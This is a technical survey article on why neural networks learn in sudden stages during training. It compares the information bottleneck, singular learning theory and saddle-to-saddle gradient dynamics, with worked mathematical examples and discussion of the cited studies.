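# The information bottleneck and singular learning theory as explanations of sudden changes in neural network training

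## Sudden changes during training and the two theories that address them

Researchers have used two mathematical theories, the information bottleneck and singular learning theory, to explain why neural networks often learn in sudden steps. During training, a network's error can stay almost level for a long time and then drop quickly as its internal structure changes. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) starts from a well-known case in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Some of BERT's attention heads, the components that control which other words affect the processing of a given word, come to follow grammatical relations at about the time the error falls sharply.

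Both theories began outside the study of training. The information bottleneck concerns how much information a good summary of data must retain. Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. An input X, such as an image or a sentence, passes through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The values a hidden layer produces for an input are its representation of that input, written T. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers Y, averaged over examples. Training lowers the loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly draws a small random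 batch of examples, finds the direction in parameter space in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction.

### Information, landscapes and posteriors

Entropy, H, measures in bits how uncertain a variable is. Suppose the input X is two fair coin flips. Its four values are equally likely, so H(X) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Mutual information, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), measures how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. If the label Y is the first flip, knowing Y leaves only the second flip uncertain, so I(X;Y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

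A hidden layer that copies both flips has I(X;T) = 2 and I(T;Y) = 1. A layer that keeps only the first flip has I(X;T) = 1 and still has I(T;Y) = 1, so it has dropped one bit of information about the input without making Y harder to predict. A layer that keeps only the second flip is just as compressed but has I(T;Y) = 0, so it is useless for predicting Y.

Singular learning theory deals with parameters instead of activations. The loss landscape shows the loss as height above parameter space, with one horizontal dimension for each parameter. A minimum is a level point surrounded by higher ground, while a saddle is a level point from which the ground falls in at least one direction. Gradients near a saddle are small, so training slows there and the loss curve shows a plateau.

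A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all parameter settings w. After n examples, it reweights all the settings at once instead of moving across the landscape from one to another. The new distribution, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior times exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. As n grows, probability can shift between distant regions. Suppose one region has a thousand times the prior volume of another, but the smaller region has a loss lower by 0.02. The ratio of the smaller region's weight to the larger's is then 0.001 × exp(0.02n). At 250 examples the larger region holds about 87% of the combined weight, at 345 the two have equal weight, and at 450 the smaller region holds 89%. This calculation keeps the volumes fixed, but in singular learning theory the effective volumes also shrink as n grows, at rates that the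 local learning coefficient measures.

### Three variables along which something can change sharply

The information bottleneck method looks for the representation T that minimises I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), so a larger β puts more weight on prediction. In the coin example, the best representation keeps nothing when β is below 1 and the entire first flip when β is above 1. This jump at β = 1 can be calculated without reference to a network or training run. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) state in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that critical values of β in general depend only on the joint distribution of X and Y. They conjecture that the best layers of a network sit just past such values.

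In singular learning theory, the variable is the sample size n. Each n has its own posterior, so going from 345 examples to 346 means recalculating the posterior on a larger dataset rather than taking another training step. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) state in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that jumps of the posterior and jumps during SGD are not necessarily related. SGD may not follow a jump of the posterior if the two regions of weights are far apart or separated by a high barrier. In their small test network, the posterior moved from one arrangement of weights to another when n was between 600 and 700, but they had never observed SGD making that move.

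In practice, people observe sudden changes as training steps accumulate, whereas the information bottleneck describes transitions as β changes and singular learning theory describes them as the sample size n changes. Using either theory to explain a training curve therefore requires the further claim that SGD behaves as if β or n were rising, and that claim needs separate evidence. Training steps are easy to confuse with sample size because the number of steps and the number of examples grow together in a run that never reuses data.

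The term "phase transition" makes this mistake easier to make. In physics, a phase transition is a point at which some quantity stops being a smooth function of a control parameter. An exact optimum can do this in a small system, as the coin-flip optimum does, but a posterior generally cannot. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) use the amount of training data as the control parameter and note that a true transition exists only in the limit of a large system and becomes smoother at finite size. The handover in the two-region example is smooth in this way, spread across some 200 examples. Machine learning papers often use "phase transition" for any fast drop in a training curve, but "phase-like change" is a better name for that because it leaves the cause open.

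### A staircase with a known cause

One kind of staged learning can be explained without either theory. It occurs in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions, whose output is W₂W₁x. The network can compute only linear functions of its input, but its training is nonlinear because the two weight matrices are multiplied together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training dynamics exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They count layers of units, so they call this a three-layer network. Their solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and small starting weights that are balanced between the layers and aligned so that features do not interfere with one another.

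A feature here is one independent pattern linking inputs to outputs, and its strength s says how strongly the pattern shows in the data. The network carries it as a product u = ab, with one weight from each layer, and the feature contributes ½(s − ab)² to the loss. Gradient descent changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). With a and b equal, the product obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

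The factor u produces the plateau. While u is tiny its growth is tiny too, however large the remaining error. Saxe and colleagues integrate this equation to get the time from any starting size to any later one, and setting the later size to s/2 gives the time at which the feature is half learned:

t = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1),

where u₀ is the starting size and the unit of time is the time constant, which a smaller learning rate lengthens.

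With u₀ = 0.001, a feature of strength 4 is half learned at t ≈ 1.04 and a feature of strength 1 at t ≈ 3.45. The loss starts near 8.5 and falls to roughly 0.5 as the strong feature grows from 10% to 90% of its full size between t = 0.76 and t = 1.31. The loss then stays nearly flat until the weak feature reaches 10% at t = 2.36. Making u₀ a thousand times smaller delays the half-learned times to about 1.90 and 6.91 but doesn't change how long each feature takes to grow from 10% to 90%, so each step looks sharper compared with the longer time before it.

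Each u in this network follows a smooth S-shaped curve, so nothing in the network jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns more generally that a sharp transition in test loss or accuracy does not imply an abrupt change in any single component.

In the linear network, gradient dynamics alone produce each plateau and the drop that follows. Each drop also adds one to the rank of the function the network computes, which is the number of independent patterns it uses. The derivation involves neither mutual information nor a posterior. A plateau followed by a drop is therefore not by itself evidence for either theory, even when complexity rises at the same time. To add to this explanation, either theory has to predict something that it does not, such as which stages will occur in a network where the equations have no solution.

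### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics in nonlinear networks

In the linear network, training starts near a saddle where all weights are zero and leaves it as the strongest feature grows. It then slows near a second saddle, where only that feature is present, and the pattern repeats with the next feature. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and it may occur only in linear networks.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves that whenever a narrow network has a level point in its loss landscape, every wider network of the same design has level points at which it computes the same function. Under mild conditions, these points are saddles if the wider network can reach a lower loss. The paper also shows that training preserves certain weight patterns. For instance, two units with identical weights receive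 identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. A network near such a pattern behaves like a narrower one, and training can then bring its units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) into use one or a few at a time.

In linear networks, the stages are separated because the features differ in strength, as described above. In a simplified form of attention, they are separated because random initialisation gives the units slightly different starting values, and growth resembling dv/dt = v² magnifies these differences. Two units that start at 0.001 and 0.0009 differ by about 10%, but when the first reaches 1, the second is still below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues inferred from this that adding heads should shorten the plateaus in the attention model, while adding units to a linear network should do little, and their simulations matched both predictions.

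The mechanism works only if the network starts near one of the self-preserving patterns and leaves each saddle along another such pattern. Networks with large random initial weights almost never meet the first condition, and networks with the tanh activation function probably fail the second. Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics only for two-layer networks, although their results on saddles cover deep ones.

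The firmest results for deep networks concern the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, find that with smooth activation functions such as tanh, the length of the plateau depends on how many layers start with small weights. If two layers start at a small scale ε, the plateau length grows like log(1/ε); if r layers do, with r at least 3, it grows like 1/ε^(r−2). At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these factors are about 5 for two layers and 10,000 for four. They also find that when the network has a single output, several features of the target leave the saddle together, in proportions fixed in advance, so the number of drops in a loss curve is not a reliable count of what the network has learned. For deep networks with the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics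 in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that along the best escape route one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers, much as a single feature does in the linear case.

The linear model can also be a good approximation outside the cases it was designed for. *Position* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simple linear model, fitted only to the first skill a two-layer ReLU network acquired, also tracked the later skills, whether the experimenters varied training time, data or network size.

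Much less is settled about training after the first escape. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle behaviour over the whole course of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. In larger and noisier settings, this behaviour becomes hard to separate from high-dimensional statistical effects, according to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026). The baseline is therefore well supported for small networks with small initial weights, but it is a plausible guess for a realistic transformer (the attention-based design behind current language models).

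### Where sample size and training time meet

Catteau and colleagues make the link between data and time explicit in a solvable model of attention heads that must pick out the one informative item in a sequence of noise. The control parameter is the number of training sequences divided by the dimension of each item. As this ratio passes critical values, the best-fitting heads align with the hidden features, starting with the strongest, and the test error is not smooth at those values. These are phase transitions in the strict sense, although the derivation assumes that a method from statistical physics is valid here, which simulations support.

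They then train the same model on an endless supply of fresh data, starting from very small weights, and calculate when the first feature emerges. In a suitable limit, the rescaled training time and the rescaled critical sample size both equal 1/C, where C is the steepest downward curvature of the loss at the starting saddle along that feature. The limit involves enormous dimension and vanishing initial weights for the training time, and very strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) for the sample size. The linear network behaves similarly. If t is divided by ln(1/u₀) and u₀ shrinks towards zero, each smooth climb becomes a true step at 1/(2s).

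This link is about as good as one could hope for, but it covers only the first transition of a one-layer model in an extreme limit. Catteau and colleagues also trained small BERT models separately on fixed datasets of different sizes, and found that the grammatical heads appear over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. That result is consistent with a transition in sample size, but finite experiments cannot establish one. Catteau and colleagues also allow that other changes in capability may be due purely to training dynamics.

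### How the two theories came to be applied to training

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a principled way to compress a signal while keeping what matters in it, as a transcript keeps the words of a recording. Their paper does not discuss neural networks, but sixteen years later Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the idea to them by treating the layers as a chain of summaries of the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, first made the claim about training time. They reported that SGD fits the labels and then spends most of its time discarding information about the inputs.

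Singular learning theory originated with the statistician Sumio Watanabe, whose 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* describes how the posterior behaves in models like neural networks. Chen and colleagues first applied it to training in 2023, when they compared SGD runs with posteriors in the same small network. They proposed that each sudden change in training has an underlying posterior transition between the same two regions of parameter space, and called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Later work has mostly followed the method in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which models the optimiser's path as an idealised Bayesian learning process, derives predictions, and tests them on networks trained in the ordinary way. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) treats the theory as verified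 for Bayesian learning in small models, but still describes its connection to stagewise SGD training as conjectural.

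## Theory: what the information bottleneck proves about transitions and compression

The information bottleneck grew out of rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits can describe a signal X if the description may be wrong by some average amount. The theory requires a measure of error, and for speech or images nobody knows the right one. Tishby and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a second variable, Y. They counted information in X as relevant if it helps to predict Y, and the rest can be discarded.

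### The objective and its solution

The task is to turn X into a summary T with the smallest possible I(X;T) while keeping a fixed amount of information about Y. T may involve randomness, but it depends on Y only through X. The usual way to solve a constrained problem like this is to attach the constraint to the objective with a multiplier, β, which gives

L = I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

At β = 0, only compression matters, so the best T is a constant. As β goes to infinity, prediction dominates, and the best T keeps every distinction between inputs that affects the prediction of Y.

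A constant T is optimal for every β up to 1. T cannot contain more information about Y than about X, so L is at least (1 − β)I(T;Y), which is never negative when β ≤ 1. A constant T gives L = 0, which is therefore the minimum.

The curve of the largest achievable I(T;Y) against I(X;T) rises from the origin and flattens out. Its slope at each optimum is 1/β. At the optimum for β = 5, more information about the input adds information about the label at a rate of a fifth of a bit per bit.

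To find the optimal T, Tishby and colleagues set the derivative of L with respect to p(t|x) to zero, where p(t|x) is the probability that input x receives summary t. The result is three equations:

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x, β)

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The top equation assigns each input mostly to summaries that predict the label as that input does, and a larger β makes the matching stricter. The other two equations keep the probabilities consistent with that assignment. The derivation produces D as the measure of error that rate-distortion theory lacked.

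In these equations, the assignment and the predictions each depend on the other. Tishby and colleagues proved that iterating the equations converges, though different starting points may lead to different solutions.

### Why features enter at critical values of β

A constant representation satisfies these equations at every β. If all summaries give the same prediction, the exponential is the same for all of them, so the input has no effect on which summary it gets. Whether this solution is stable depends on β.

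Suppose the summaries' predictions differ very slightly, so that p(y|t) = p(y)[1 + εg(y)], where ε is small and g is a function of the label that depends on t. The top equation then moves inputs slightly towards the summaries that give their labels higher probability, by an amount proportional to β. Putting the new assignment into the bottom equation returns the original difference multiplied by βρ², where ρ is the correlation between g(Y) and the function of the input that best predicts it. This is exact for any g that the two equations only rescale, and every other g is a weighted sum of such functions. With repeated updates, the difference dies away if βρ² is below 1, but if βρ² is above 1 it grows until T separates inputs that it previously treated alike. The first feature therefore appears at β = 1/ρ² for the largest available ρ.

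In the coin example, where Y is the first flip, ρ = 1 and the threshold is 1. If Y matches that flip only 90% of the time, ρ falls to 0.8 and the threshold rises to 1/0.64, or about 1.56.

The same analysis shows that the cycle slows down near a threshold, an effect physicists call critical slowing down. For a label with two values, *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) gives a convergence time proportional to 1/(1 − βλ₂), where λ₂ is an eigenvalue that corresponds to ρ² here. With λ₂ = 0.8, this factor is 5 at β = 1 and 125 at β = 1.24.

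### The Gaussian case

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the problem exactly for X and Y that are jointly Gaussian. The best T is then a linear projection of X plus Gaussian noise. New dimensions enter at β = 1/(1 − λ), where the values λ are eigenvalues of a matrix that compares the variance of X once Y is known with its variance beforehand. If X and Y consist of independent pairs of features, each pair has λ = 1 − ρ², so the threshold is again 1/ρ². Above it, the formula of Chechik and colleagues gives the information that T carries about that input feature as

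½ log₂[(β − 1)ρ²/(1 − ρ²)] bits.

Take two pairs with ρ² = 0.8 and ρ² = 0.5. Their thresholds are 1.25 and 2.

| β | Bits about the stronger input feature | Bits about the weaker input feature | Total bits about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 3.81 | 2.81 | 1.63 |

X contains 1.66 bits of information about Y in total. Raising β from 5 to 50 adds 3.6 bits about the input but only 0.3 bits about Y.

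The number of dimensions in T jumps from 0 to 1 to 2, but each feature contributes zero bits when it first enters. I(X;T) and I(T;Y) therefore change continuously with β and only their slopes jump, so these are second-order phase transitions. The original coin example jumps all at once because its label has no noise. For noisy Gaussian features, even a perfect optimiser that moved steadily through β would produce kinks in I(T;Y) but no sudden rise.

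The transitions do not depend on Shannon's measure of information. *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2023) replaced it with two other families of measures and found similar transitions in the Gaussian case.

### Predicting transitions on real data

*Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) extended the analysis to general distributions and to every transition after the first. It defines a transition as the point where, as β increases, the best representation changes from a minimum of the objective to a saddle point. Just above this critical β, some small change to p(t|x) therefore lowers the objective.

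Wu and Fischer proved that a transition happens when β equals a quantity G, which can be calculated from the optimal representation. Under a mild technical condition, G is again 1/ρ², but ρ now measures the correlation that T has not yet captured. Among the inputs that share a value of T, some function of the input and some function of the label correlate most strongly, and ρ is the largest such correlation over all values of T. Each transition therefore adds the strongest remaining relationship between input and label. Wu and Fischer conjecture that a problem with k classes has at most k − 1 transitions.

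The method trains one ordinary classifier to estimate the label probabilities for each input, then uses the self-consistent equations to locate the critical values. On an artificial dataset with three inputs and three labels, the two predicted transitions fell exactly where the computed optimum changed.

The harder test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, restricted to four classes with a different amount of label noise in each. The method predicted three transitions. Two closely matched the values of β at which networks began to recognise classes 3 and 0. Networks learned class 1, the noisiest, earlier than predicted. Wu and Fischer suggest this may be because the networks minimised a tractable approximation to the objective. The networks did learn the classes in order of increasing noise (2, 3, 0, 1).

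Wu and Fischer added 20% label noise to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The method predicted nine transitions, one fewer than the number of classes. It accurately predicted where learning begins. It predicted no transitions between β = 1.21 and β = 1.61, which matched a stretch where both mutual informations rose smoothly. It seems to have missed transitions at larger β. They picked out the observed transitions by eye, and several predicted transitions were not visible in I(T;Y), so the predictions match the observations less closely on CIFAR-10 than on the artificial data.

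These experiments used a separate network for each value of β, each trained from a new random initialization, so every point on the accuracy curves is the final result of a different training run. The curves are good evidence that critical values of β exist and can be predicted, but they don't show the order of events within a run.

### From β to training time

Tishby and Zaslavsky base their proposal that layers sit just past critical values of β on an argument about what one unit can compute. A sigmoid unit, whose output lies between 0 and 1, can give the exact probability of a class if its inputs are independent once the class is known. Correlations between the inputs break this condition, so the network needs another layer to change the representation. Tishby and Zaslavsky argue that the eigenvalues of these correlations also set the critical values of β.

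The point about a single unit is standard probability. Tishby and Zaslavsky only sketch the link between the correlations and the critical values. Their proposal concerns the best design for a network. In it, moving from one layer to the next corresponds to lowering β, and training time does not appear.

Gradient descent may not even learn features in the order in which they enter as β rises. In the two-layer linear network described earlier, a feature of strength s takes a time roughly proportional to 1/s to learn. For inputs of unit variance, s is ρ multiplied by the standard deviation of the output. Expressing one output in units ten times smaller makes the network learn its feature about ten times sooner, but doesn't change the mutual information or the threshold 1/ρ². Suppose the feature with ρ² = 0.8 has an output with standard deviation 1, and the feature with ρ² = 0.5 has one with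 standard deviation 3. Their strengths are about 0.89 and 2.12, so gradient descent learns the feature with ρ² = 0.5 first, although it enters later as β rises.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed a mechanism for how compression happens during training. Early on, the average gradient in each layer is much larger than its variation between batches, so the weights drift steadily towards lower error. Later the variation exceeds the average, which has become small, so the weights wander at random among settings with low error. In their networks the change came after about 350 passes through the data. They argue that the wandering maximises the entropy of the weights by spreading them over as many low-error settings as possible, and that this maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once T is known, and so lowers I(X;T).

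The change in the gradients is an empirical finding, and one would expect it whenever the training error levels off. The claim about maximum entropy requires the noise to have constant strength and be equal in all directions, the weights to stay within a bounded region, and training to last long enough. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did not prove that SGD meets these conditions, and their measurements suggest that the noise differs between layers and eventually shrinks.

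The step from the weights to the inputs is the weakest. The entropy of the weights describes the variety of networks that training could reach, whereas H(X|T) describes how much information about the input one network loses. High entropy in the weights does not imply that a typical network loses much. For example, a random square matrix is almost always invertible, so a layer that multiplies its input by such a matrix and then applies tanh loses nothing. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby remark that even random weights keep most of the information about X and Y in the lower layers of their networks. They wrote that they would present a rigorous analysis elsewhere.

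Even if every step held, diffusion would be an odd explanation for a sudden change. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby note that in simple diffusion entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so compression would slow down as it went on. They use this to explain why depth helps. If removing 6 nats of information takes about e⁶ ≈ 400 units of time, removing 2 nats in each of three layers takes only about 3e² ≈ 22. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

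Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also hypothesize that the layers end up near critical points because the random wandering of SGD slows down there. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* also describes slowing near a threshold, but it occurs when iterating the self-consistent equations, which is a different procedure from SGD. Whether networks show the compression at all is an experimental question, and later studies disagreed with Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's.

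### Does compressing the input improve generalisation?

The other half of the information bottleneck account is that losing input information helps a network on new data. Tishby and Zaslavsky started from a proved bound on how far an estimate of I(T;Y) from n examples can exceed the true value. The error is at most of order K|Y|/√n, where K is the number of values T can take and |Y| is the number of labels. They replaced K with 2^I(X;T), as a measure of the effective number of values, and concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation. But an upper bound on the error can show only that compression is sufficient for good results, not that it is necessary, because the error can be small even when the bound is large.

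A later conjecture put 2^I(X;T)/n inside a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. If the conjecture were true, removing one bit of input information would tighten the bound as much as doubling the training set. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the proof was incomplete, and that a counterexample by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues shows the bound fails when the network learns its encoder (the layers that turn X into T) from the same training data.

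A network can compress its inputs heavily and fit its training data without generalizing. In a two-class problem, for example, the encoder could be a lookup table that maps each training input to its correct label and every other input to 0. Its output T would hold at most one bit about the input X, and the training error would be zero, but the network would have learned nothing it could use on new inputs.

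Kawaguchi and colleagues proved two results to replace the conjecture. If the encoder does not depend on the training data, the gap is at most of order √[(I(X;T|Y) + 1)/n], ignoring logarithmic factors. Here I(X;T|Y) is the information T contains about the input beyond what it contains about the label. In the original coin example, it is one bit for a layer that copies both flips and zero for a layer that keeps only the first.

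If the encoder does learn from the training data, the bound becomes

√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S))/n],

again up to constants and logarithmic factors, where φ is the encoder and S is the training set. The new term is the information the encoder has absorbed about the particular examples it was trained on, and it is what makes the bound large for the lookup table. The theorem uses whichever layer gives the smallest bound. With depth, information about the input tends to fall while information about the training set rises. Kawaguchi and colleagues state that controlling these quantities is one way to control generalisation, and not a necessary one.

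They also tested how well these quantities predict the gap. Across 216 small networks, with an estimate of I(X;T) held roughly constant, the correlation with the gap was 0.38 for I(X;T|Y) and 0.41 for the sum of the two terms. Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the sum had a correlation of 0.85 and the best measure based on I(X;T) alone had 0.72. The rank correlations were nearly equal, at 0.86 and 0.85. Input compression is therefore associated with a smaller gap in these image classifiers. But the experiments compared finished networks, so they cannot show that losing input information during training caused the smaller gap.

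Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) argue in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* that an earlier bound of this type contains a second term, which grows with the number of possible representations and is much larger than the mutual information in realistic cases. They say the bounds of Kawaguchi and colleagues have similar shortcomings. They also point to experiments in which generalisation followed geometric compression, the gathering of representations into a few tight clusters, more closely than it followed I(X;T).

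Their most basic objection is that mutual information does not measure how simple a representation is. Any reversible transformation of T leaves I(X;T) unchanged, even if it makes a straight boundary between two classes extremely complicated. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had acknowledged this and proposed adding noise so that mutual information would reflect the distance between inputs. I(X;T) is also infinite for many deterministic networks with continuous inputs.

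Sefidgaran and colleagues replace I(X;T) with the length of the shortest joint description of the representations of a training set and a test set. For a problem with k classes, their bound has the form

2√[(2 × description length + k + 2)/n].

This measure reflects the structure of the encoder and gives useful bounds for deterministic networks. It also applies to geometric compression, because a few tight clusters can be described briefly.

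### Information in the weights

The lookup table scores well on I(X;T) because its complexity is in the encoder. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) instead apply the bottleneck to the network's weights. They measure I(w;D), the information that the trained weights w contain about the training set D. They treat w as random because it depends on the data, the initial weights and any noise added during training.

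Achille and Soatto split the usual classification loss into four parts. The first is the error that would remain even with full knowledge of how the data arise. The second is what the weights fail to capture about that process, and the third is the mismatch between the network's predictions and the best ones its weights allow. The fourth, which is subtracted, is the information about the training labels that the weights have memorised and that is useless for any other data. A network can therefore lower its training loss by memorising. To discourage this, they add a penalty γI(w;D) to the loss. When γ is at least 1, this penalty is at least as large as the memorised part.

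This implies a sharp transition when the labels are random and there is nothing else to learn. With ten classes, memorising one label lowers the loss by ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats and requires at least 2.30 nats of information in the weights, so the net gain is 2.30(1 − γ) nats per label. The best solution therefore switches from memorising every label to memorising none as γ rises past 1, whatever the size of the dataset or the design of the network.

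Achille and Soatto tested this on CIFAR-10 with random labels. They could not compute I(w;D), so they penalised an upper bound on it that assumes a particular kind of noise in the weights. They trained three network architectures on 10,000 images each. As γ increased, each network switched sharply from fitting the labels completely to not fitting them, at a value somewhat below 1. In a separate test with γ = 0.1, fitting random labels took about 3 nats per image by this measure. If storing a label takes 3 nats and lowers the loss by 2.30 nats, the switch should come at about γ = 0.77, which is roughly consistent with the first test.

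The information needed to fit real labels, by contrast, levels off as the dataset grows, because the network only has to learn the underlying pattern once. A network can then fit the data without memorising it for a wide range of γ above 1. This makes information in the weights a better guide to overfitting than the number of parameters, which is the same for real and random labels.

Achille and Soatto also connect information in the weights to information in the activations. For one layer with noisy weights, and under some assumptions about the inputs, they prove that less information in the weights means a lower sum of I(X;T) and a measure of the dependence between units. For several layers, they prove only an upper bound on I(X;T), which may be loose. They propose that this connection explains the compression Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported. The explanation requires SGD to reduce information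 in the weights even when the training objective doesn't penalize it, which they support with earlier work that holds under certain conditions. It also applies only to activations computed with noisy weights, which an ordinary trained network doesn't have.

Like β, γ is fixed before training, and the experiments compare separate runs. If the upper bound measures information relative to a fixed prior, then at γ = 1 the distribution over weights that minimises the penalised loss is the Bayesian posterior. Achille and Soatto also show that flat minima, where the loss hardly changes as the weights move, need little information, because the weights can be stored at low precision. Singular learning theory makes a related idea exact by measuring how the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the permitted error goes to zero.

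## Theory: what singular learning theory proves about transitions and complexity

Singular learning theory starts from models that classical statistics leaves out. A regular model meets two conditions: different parameter settings always give different predictions, and any small change to the parameters alters the predictions at a nonzero rate. With enough data, its posterior approaches a Gaussian, a single bell-shaped peak that narrows around the best setting. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) calls a model singular if it fails either condition, and neural networks fail both.

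Some redundancies exist almost everywhere in parameter space. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. This kind of redundancy only lowers the effective number of parameters by a fixed amount. Other redundancies exist only at particular parameter settings. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. Solutions can therefore differ in how redundant they are. In a 2024 podcast interview (AXRP, episode 31), the mathematician Daniel Murfet called these differences, and the way Bayesian learning trades them off, the heart of the theory.

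Even a network with only two weights, a and b, that computes y = abx is singular. If the true relation is y = x, the best weights form the curve ab = 1. If the true relation is y = 0, they form the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. The posterior then concentrates around this cross, so it isn't Gaussian.

### The local learning coefficient

Near a local minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. Watanabe proved that if the loss is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, then as ε goes to zero

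V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) and is unrelated to the eigenvalues written λ in the previous section. The multiplicity m is a positive integer, and c is a constant.

With one weight w and loss w², the excess loss is at most ε when |w| ≤ √ε. This interval has length V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. A network that computes w²x has this second loss if the true slope is zero. At ε = 0.0001, the two intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2. Making ε sixteen times smaller cuts the first to a quarter of its length but the second only to half.

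In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near its minimum behaves like a sum of d squares. The parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. If the model has ten parameters but the loss is a sum of only eight squares, λ = 4.

The crossed lines illustrate the effect of the multiplicity m. Their loss is a²b², and within the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss at most ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The curve ab = 1 also has λ = 1/2, but m = 1. The crossing therefore adds a logarithmic factor to the area without changing the exponent of ε.

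A basin can be wide and flat without having a low LLC. The loss 0.01w² is flatter than w² everywhere, but it still has λ = 1/2, because the extra width affects only the constant c. The interval of near-optimal weights for 0.01w² is longer than that for w⁴ when ε is above 0.0001 and shorter when ε is below it. Lau and colleagues describe λ informally as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the permitted error is halved, which is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

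### The free energy formula and the crossover

The posterior weight of a region, before normalisation, is the integral of the prior times exp(−nLₙ) over that region. Settings whose loss exceeds the region's minimum L by much more than 1/n contribute little, so the integral is roughly exp(−nL) × V(1/n). Minus its logarithm is the local free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant.

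For the single weight with loss w² and a flat prior, the integral of exp(−nw²) is √(π/n). Its negative logarithm is ½ log n plus a constant, which matches the formula. For a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard method of model selection. The proof assumes independent samples, an analytic loss and a condition that limits random fluctuations in the measured loss. The loss of a ReLU network is not always analytic, and Chen and colleagues found that the loss of their own small network is not analytic at some of its level points.

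Now take two regions, where region 2 has the lower loss and the higher λ. Without the smaller terms, their free energies are equal when

n(L₁ − L₂) = (λ₂ − λ₁) log n.

The left side is region 2's advantage from fitting better, which grows in proportion to n. The right side is region 1's advantage from being more degenerate, which grows only with log n. Region 1 therefore holds more of the posterior at small n, and region 2 holds more at large n.

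In Chen and colleagues' network, one arrangement of the weights has a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7, and another has a loss of 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. The equation gives a crossover at about 445 examples. The second arrangement has larger weights, which the prior makes less probable. Chen and colleagues add a constant of 2.75 to account for this, which moves the crossover to 601, at the lower end of the range in which they saw the posterior shift. So the constant terms can matter a good deal, even though they become negligible as n grows.

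The formula also gives the width of the transition. The second arrangement holds 10% of the pair's combined weight at about 480 examples and 90% at about 720, so the change is gradual. The width relative to n is roughly proportional to 1/[(λ₂ − λ₁) log n], so a transition in which λ changes by several hundred would look abrupt.

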